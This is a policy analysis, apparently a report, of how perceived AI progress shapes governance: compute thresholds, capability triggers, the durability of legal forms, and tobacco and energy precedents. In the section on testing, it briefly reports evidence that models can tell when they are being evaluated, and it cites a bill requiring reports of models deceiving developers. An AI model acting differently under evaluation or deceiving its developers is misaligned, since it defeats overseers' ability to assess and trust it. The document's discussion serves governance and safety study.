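| US and Britain after ChatGPT, 2023 | **Fit** | **Misfit:** both gained | **Unclear:** old measures on present harms, new ones on frontier risk |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2023 | **Fit** | **Misfit:** rules on both advanced | **Unclear:** one tier prepared, one new |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | **Unclear:** passed and vetoed while AI seemed fast | **Unclear:** deepfake bills became law, but no sign that the veto helped them | **Misfit:** fully drafted, then vetoed |
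| Washington, January to July 2025 | **Misfit:** attention fell while AI seemed fast | **Unclear:** child safety gained, discrimination lost | **Fit:** Take It Down Act dated from 2024 |
| Washington after GPT-5, August to December 2025 | **Unclear:** attention was already low | **Unclear:** Meta investigation followed a leak | **Unclear:** no major AI statute passed |
| California and New York, late 2025 | **Misfit:** frontier laws enacted amid plateau talk | **Misfit:** California enacted both kinds | **Fit:** legislators reworked earlier proposals |
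| EU delay to high-risk rules, 2025 to 2026 | **Unclear:** rules for general-purpose models unchanged | **Unclear:** discrimination rules lost, but the push to simplify was older | **Unclear:** goal set in 2024, text written later |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | **Fit:** but the advance was mainly in cybersecurity | **Misfit:** House also passed children's measures | **Fit:** testing body and export powers already existed |
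| Incidents and resignations, July to December 2026 | **Unclear:** incidents and alarm about pace rose together | **Misfit:** concern about both grew | **Misfit:** several bills ready, none enacted |

The first prediction fits three episodes, all of which occurred while belief in rapid progress was growing. Neither plateau clearly supports it, because the first plateau began just after an election and the second began when federal attention was already low. Perceived acceleration may well raise attention even if a perceived plateau does little to lower it.

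The second prediction doesn't clearly fit any of the nine episodes. The third fits better, but SB 1047 and the federal bills of 2026 failed even though drafts were ready, so preparation seems helpful but not sufficient. The table also covers only conspicuous episodes. It leaves out quiet months in which people changed their minds about AI and governments did nothing, and those months would count against the first prediction.

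### A study that would settle more

A better test would begin with a weekly index of how people describe AI's progress, built from newspapers, newsletters, hearings and legislators' posts. Coders would record whether each item describes AI as stalling or speeding up, separately from any claims about slow adoption or overpriced shares. The researchers would then compare the index with measured progress, such as METR's time horizons, to find weeks when the two differed.

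They would also need bills and hearings sorted by type of risk, and much of that work has been done. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on an MIT-led project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents on how thoroughly each covers 24 kinds of risk. If they added dates, they could use those scores to check whether the share devoted to frontier risk moved with the index. Hand-checking would still matter, because Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried a language model for classifying risk and found it unreliable, although today's models are much stronger.

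Choosing the time lags is harder, because a senator can post about a new model the day it is released, while SB 53 took about nine months from introduction to signature. The study would therefore test delays of weeks for posts, months for hearings, and a year or more for laws, and these should be set before the results are known. It should also test the reverse order. If officials turned against regulation first and talk of a plateau increased afterwards, the talk was probably a justification, as it seems to have been for David Sacks.

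Comparing states can't show the total effect of perceived pace, because all fifty hear the same national argument about whether AI has stalled. But their legislatures meet at different times. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* notes that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and most other legislatures finish by July. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, California's legislature was still in session, but most could not have reacted. Researchers could compare what legislators did when perceptions of AI progress changed during a session with what they did when perceptions changed between sessions.

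Comparing Britain with the United States is the stronger test, because Britain had the same government during both plateaus and the United States did not. If attention to frontier risk fell in both countries soon after each plateau began, a change of president could not be the whole explanation. If it fell only in the United States, party control would look like the main cause.

Nobody seems to have done such a study. Schiff modelled the order of events but had no measure of beliefs about pace and used data only up to 2019. The MIT project classified documents by risk but did not try to explain when they appeared. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, a paper listed for an April 2026 conference, automatically sorts speeches and congressional records to study how presidents and Congress discuss AI governance. Combining these approaches is feasible, but the largest difficulty would remain even with more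 data, because a weekly series from ChatGPT's release to December 2026 has about 210 observations but only two widely shared plateaus, one of which began four days after a presidential election.

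## Can AI rules be designed to survive changes in the perceived pace of progress?

A rule about AI can fail in two ways when people change their minds about how fast AI is improving. It may be based on an assumption about how progress happens, and so cover the wrong models once progress takes another route. Or it may cover the right models but depend on a promise or a signature that the next government can withdraw.

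### Thresholds based on training compute

The EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 53 all use the size of a training run to identify the models that need oversight. This was sensible in 2023 because larger runs improved models at a roughly predictable rate and only a few companies had enough chips to attempt them, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Developers can also estimate the size of a run before training starts, and outsiders who monitor data centres may be able to check it.

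The threshold works only if capability follows the size of the training run. According to Caputo, it would survive both a complete stall in AI, because there would be few new dangers to govern, and a return to ever larger runs. It breaks down if pretraining slows while capability keeps rising in some other way. That is roughly what happened from late 2024, when companies turned to models that reason at length before answering.

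Suppose a company trains a model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Users then let it spend 10,000 times the usual computing power on each hard question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research suggesting that ten times more computing power at the time of use often helps as much as three to ten times more pretraining. As a rule of thumb, Ord counts each tenfold increase at the time of use as 0.7 of a power of ten in pretraining. Ten thousand is four tenfold increases, so the gain is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 powers of ten, and the model performs as if its developer had trained it with 10<sup>26.8</sup> operations, which Ord gives as 10<sup>27</sup>.

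| Assumed gain from each tenfold increase at the time of use | Gain from 10,000 times more | Performs like a model trained with | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 powers of ten | 2 powers of ten | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10 times over |
| 0.7 powers of ten | 2.8 powers of ten | about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | about 60 times over |
| 1 power of ten | 4 powers of ten | 10<sup>28</sup> operations | 1,000 times over |

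Even on the lowest estimate, the model performs like one trained with ten times the EU's compute threshold, though its own training used only a tenth of that threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act counts the "cumulative compute" used in training, and Caputo thinks lawyers would have to stretch that wording a long way to include reasoning done after training. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if tests show "high impact capabilities". Caputo still expects officials to rely mainly on the threshold, because they cannot test every model and need a cutoff.

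The example has limits because many ways of using extra computing power stop helping at some point, and the gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. But a 10,000-fold increase is realistic, since OpenAI showed its o3 model using that much more computing power than the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau.

A better model can also need less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute. In its illustration, better post-training let $22 million of training match what had previously taken about $202 million. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered only GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept increasing pretraining compute a hundredfold with each generation, GPT-5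 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

If training runs keep growing instead, a fixed threshold covers more models than a regulator staffed to watch a handful can handle. The first model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators also depend on figures that companies report themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

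Ord considers a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of extra reasoning time, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Caputo suggests making cloud companies report unusually heavy use of a model, which would close more of the gap but require the companies to learn something about what their customers are doing. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU and American thresholds with Britain's voluntary approach and found that none imposed duties based on the computing power used to run a model.

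Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen, as would *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report advises against using training compute alone and against relying on company size, since small firms can build powerful models. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The revenue test can only narrow the law's scope, so it does not help cover powerful models trained with little compute.

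### Rules that wait for a test result

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when a model shows a specified ability, however its developer built it. For example, a company might have to tighten its security once a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. People who think AI has stalled can accept such a rule because it will impose little burden if they are right, while people who expect rapid progress can accept it because they expect it to apply soon. They have to agree in advance on which ability matters, but they can disagree about when a model will have it.

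AI companies already use triggers of this kind in their safety policies. In early 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That May, the company applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The trigger worked even though federal interest in frontier risk was then near its lowest point, but it depended on Anthropic to write the rule, run the tests and judge the result.

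*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, applies similar reasoning to government. It recommends basing security rules on demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Labour policy can respond to observed effects, such as lost jobs, falling wages and changes in productivity. But unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up, so legislators have to prepare them before layoffs begin. The paper also recommends that governments support research and skills continuously, whatever the forecasts.

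Separating these policies matters because AI's capabilities and its adoption can advance at different speeds. In 2026, AI quickly got better at hacking while firms were slow to adopt it, so a government with a single view of "AI progress" would probably have worried too little about hacking or too much about jobs.

Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that should make officials reconsider, including AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research. The first may not be far off. In November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about six months. That measure requires success only half the time, on self-contained tasks, so a model could reach 80 hours and still fail at most real projects of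 that length.

Sarma and colleagues do not want such signs to act as automatic "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to challenge them for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. Officials argued about what each result meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody could have specified in advance. A trigger that only starts a review is therefore easier to design than one that imposes a duty, but it leaves the decision to officials, whose view of the results may depend on the mood at the time.

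### What tests miss, and who runs them

A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks it, because testers may not find the instructions or tools the model needs to display the ability. Bommasani and colleagues also cite evidence that models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, which could lead testers to underestimate the danger.

Capability triggers are also poorly suited to duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. A company can estimate the size of a training run before it begins, but it can test the model only after at least part of the training.

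Someone also has to do the testing. When organisations decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may do nothing, as Bommasani and colleagues report of an earlier AI rule in New York. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release will be only as strong as the ability of the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to keep up with every new model. It suggests that because there are only about five leading companies, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

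Of the three December bills, only the SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argued for private verifiers in a press release carried by Capitol Releases, saying that legislators who write perfect rules and freeze them in place will fail. Competing verifiers might well adapt faster than a statute, but the need to win business from the companies they check could tempt them to be lenient.

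A company that writes its own trigger can also revise it when a new model gets close to meeting it, and a legislature can do the same under pressure from industry. Some revisions are necessary because researchers learn more about which abilities are dangerous, but it is hard for outsiders to distinguish these from revisions made to avoid the rule.

### Have capability triggers reached legislation?

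Sceptics within the AI safety movement say that capability triggers have got almost nowhere in law. The 2026 record mostly supports them on which developers are covered, but less so on what happens once a developer is covered. The June draft of the Great American AI Act applied its main duties to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, ArcaMax reported. July's FRONTIER Act used training compute, revenue and spending on AI development to determine coverage.

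Tests matter more at a later stage. All three December bills would let officials or a regulator stop a dangerous model, and each provides for outside testing that could inform the decision. According to published accounts, though, the decision would be a matter of judgment, and no named ability would automatically trigger a duty. The closest thing to an automatic trigger is the July bill's requirement that companies report certain behaviour, including a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

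Two measures come closer to the idea. The EU's "high impact capabilities" test is already law, although the compute threshold overshadows it. The clearest American example is Trump's June 2026 order, which uses government benchmarks to decide which models it covers. But the order is voluntary for companies, and the benchmarks will be secret.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bring in triggers indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Many companies' plans already contain capability thresholds, so the states can enforce these thresholds, but the companies choose where to set them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on rules of this kind, even though the politics of AI have changed dramatically since 2023.

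The June draft would have required employers to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These disclosures would give officials the evidence of economic effects that Sarma and colleagues want labour policy to follow. The FRONTIER Act kept only the draft's provisions on frontier oversight, as *Congress moves at tech pace* noted, so the more ordinary layoff measure was dropped.

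### How easily a change of mood undoes each legal form

The same duty can last for months or decades, depending on its legal form. The table compares four forms using events since 2023.

| Legal form | What it takes to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company stops complying, at little more than the cost of bad publicity | The promises seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 carried no penalties |
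| Executive order | One president's signature | Biden's order lasted less than 15 months |
| Agency programme | An official can rename or redirect it in a day, but closing it means losing staff and agreements that other officials may want | The American and British institutes kept testing models after both governments dropped "safety" from their names |
| Statute | A new vote of the legislature, and usually the executive's consent | The EU took about eight months to propose and enact a delay to its rules on high-risk uses |

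A programme can outlast the order that created or expanded it. Caputo noted in early 2025 that many rules called for by Biden's order were still in place after Trump revoked it, because each agency had to rescind its rules through its own process. Programmes can also change without a vote, as when Britain's institute dropped its work on bias.

Statutes hold up best when the mood changes, but legislatures can still weaken or delay them. Colorado's legislature cut back its own law on discriminatory algorithms, and the EU postponed duties that companies had been expecting for two years. Still, changing a statute requires a vote, which takes time and gives opponents of the change warning. The EU left its duties on general-purpose models unchanged through both perceived plateaus.

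A durable federal law can also remove protections that states have already enacted. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that its override of state laws made it harmful overall as written. The override would have ended after three years, which would have limited the damage, but it could still have stopped states from acting while AI changed a great deal. The December bills would not override stronger state laws.

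### What tobacco and energy companies gained from delay

Bommasani and colleagues use the history of tobacco to show how much harm a weak early rule can do. By the 1950s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed it. Yet the companies publicly emphasised uncertainty and lobbied for mild warnings. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Weaker federal regulation also overrode stronger state efforts, such as a proposal by South Dakota legislators for a skull and crossbones. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies knew, and in 1998 they accepted a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. By then, smokers had gone decades without clearer warnings that might have led more of them to quit.

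The energy industry also had early warnings about climate change. A report that the American Petroleum Institute commissioned in 1968 linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and higher seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later predicted global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while the company described such projections as speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet playing down the danger, six months after an engineer told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, later estimated the cost of inaction at 5% or more of world output a year, against 1% for cutting emissions. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment of the industry's research could have given governments grounds to act earlier.

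The third case, the internet, involved no deception. Its designers built it for a small group of trusted users and did not make security a priority. In 1988 a student's program spread to 5 to 10% of connected computers in a day, but the basic weaknesses remained as the network grew into a commercial system that was much harder to rebuild.

These cases are imperfect guides to AI. Tobacco and energy companies hid evidence of harm that was already strong, whereas the evidence for the worst frontier risks is still incomplete. Reviewers of the draft report objected that AI companies publish safety reports and test results, and Bommasani and colleagues said they were not claiming that the companies had the same motives. The three main cases also share a selection problem, because the feared danger turned out to be real in all of them. Cases in which governments prepared for a danger that never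 arrived would make waiting look wiser. The history supports giving outsiders early access to companies' evidence more strongly than it supports any particular limit on AI.

### Laws made in alarm

A durable law can preserve a bad rule as easily as a good one. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature regulation may favour large companies over startups, hold back open-source developers and hamper the use of AI for defence. Nobody can count the inventions a rule deterred, so these losses attract less attention than a visible accident. Sarma and colleagues also point out that officials who push the argument far enough can use the danger of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precaution.

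The EU's compute threshold is a fair example of the problem. Negotiators added it in 2023, when bigger training runs seemed to be the main route to better models. That assumption was in doubt by November 2024, nine months before companies had to comply. Caputo concludes that heavy early regulation based on a technical assumption works badly when the assumption changes.

Once a rule is in place, companies that have paid to comply may defend it against newcomers, and politicians may fear being blamed if they repeal it and an accident follows. Even public opposition may not get it repealed. The United States has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, although in a 1984 poll 65% of Americans still opposed compulsory seat belt laws. The seat belt rule saved many lives, but a harmful rule could have survived the same way.

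A statute could establish the regulator, its budget and the basic duty, and let the regulator change the details. The AI Act partly does this. Officials can consider other measures of a model's importance, such as whether it has 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues want any such law to let regulators replace a measure as well as change its value. But a regulator who can lower a threshold after an alarm can also raise it during a perceived plateau. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and seek outside advice would make that harder to do quietly.

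Incident reporting rules make sense whether people believe AI progress is stalling or speeding up, because companies have to do the work of reporting only when something has gone wrong. If progress has stalled, they will have few new dangers to report, and if it is speeding up, officials will learn about new dangers sooner. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of harms and revising it as reports come in. They also warn that companies often fail to report even when the law requires it, and that reports are of little use without staff to investigate them.

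Sarma and colleagues also argue for government experts who can test models, since their skills would be useful whether very capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They concede that many of these preparations may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as some company leaders predict, and they advise governments to begin now with whatever they can finish quickly.
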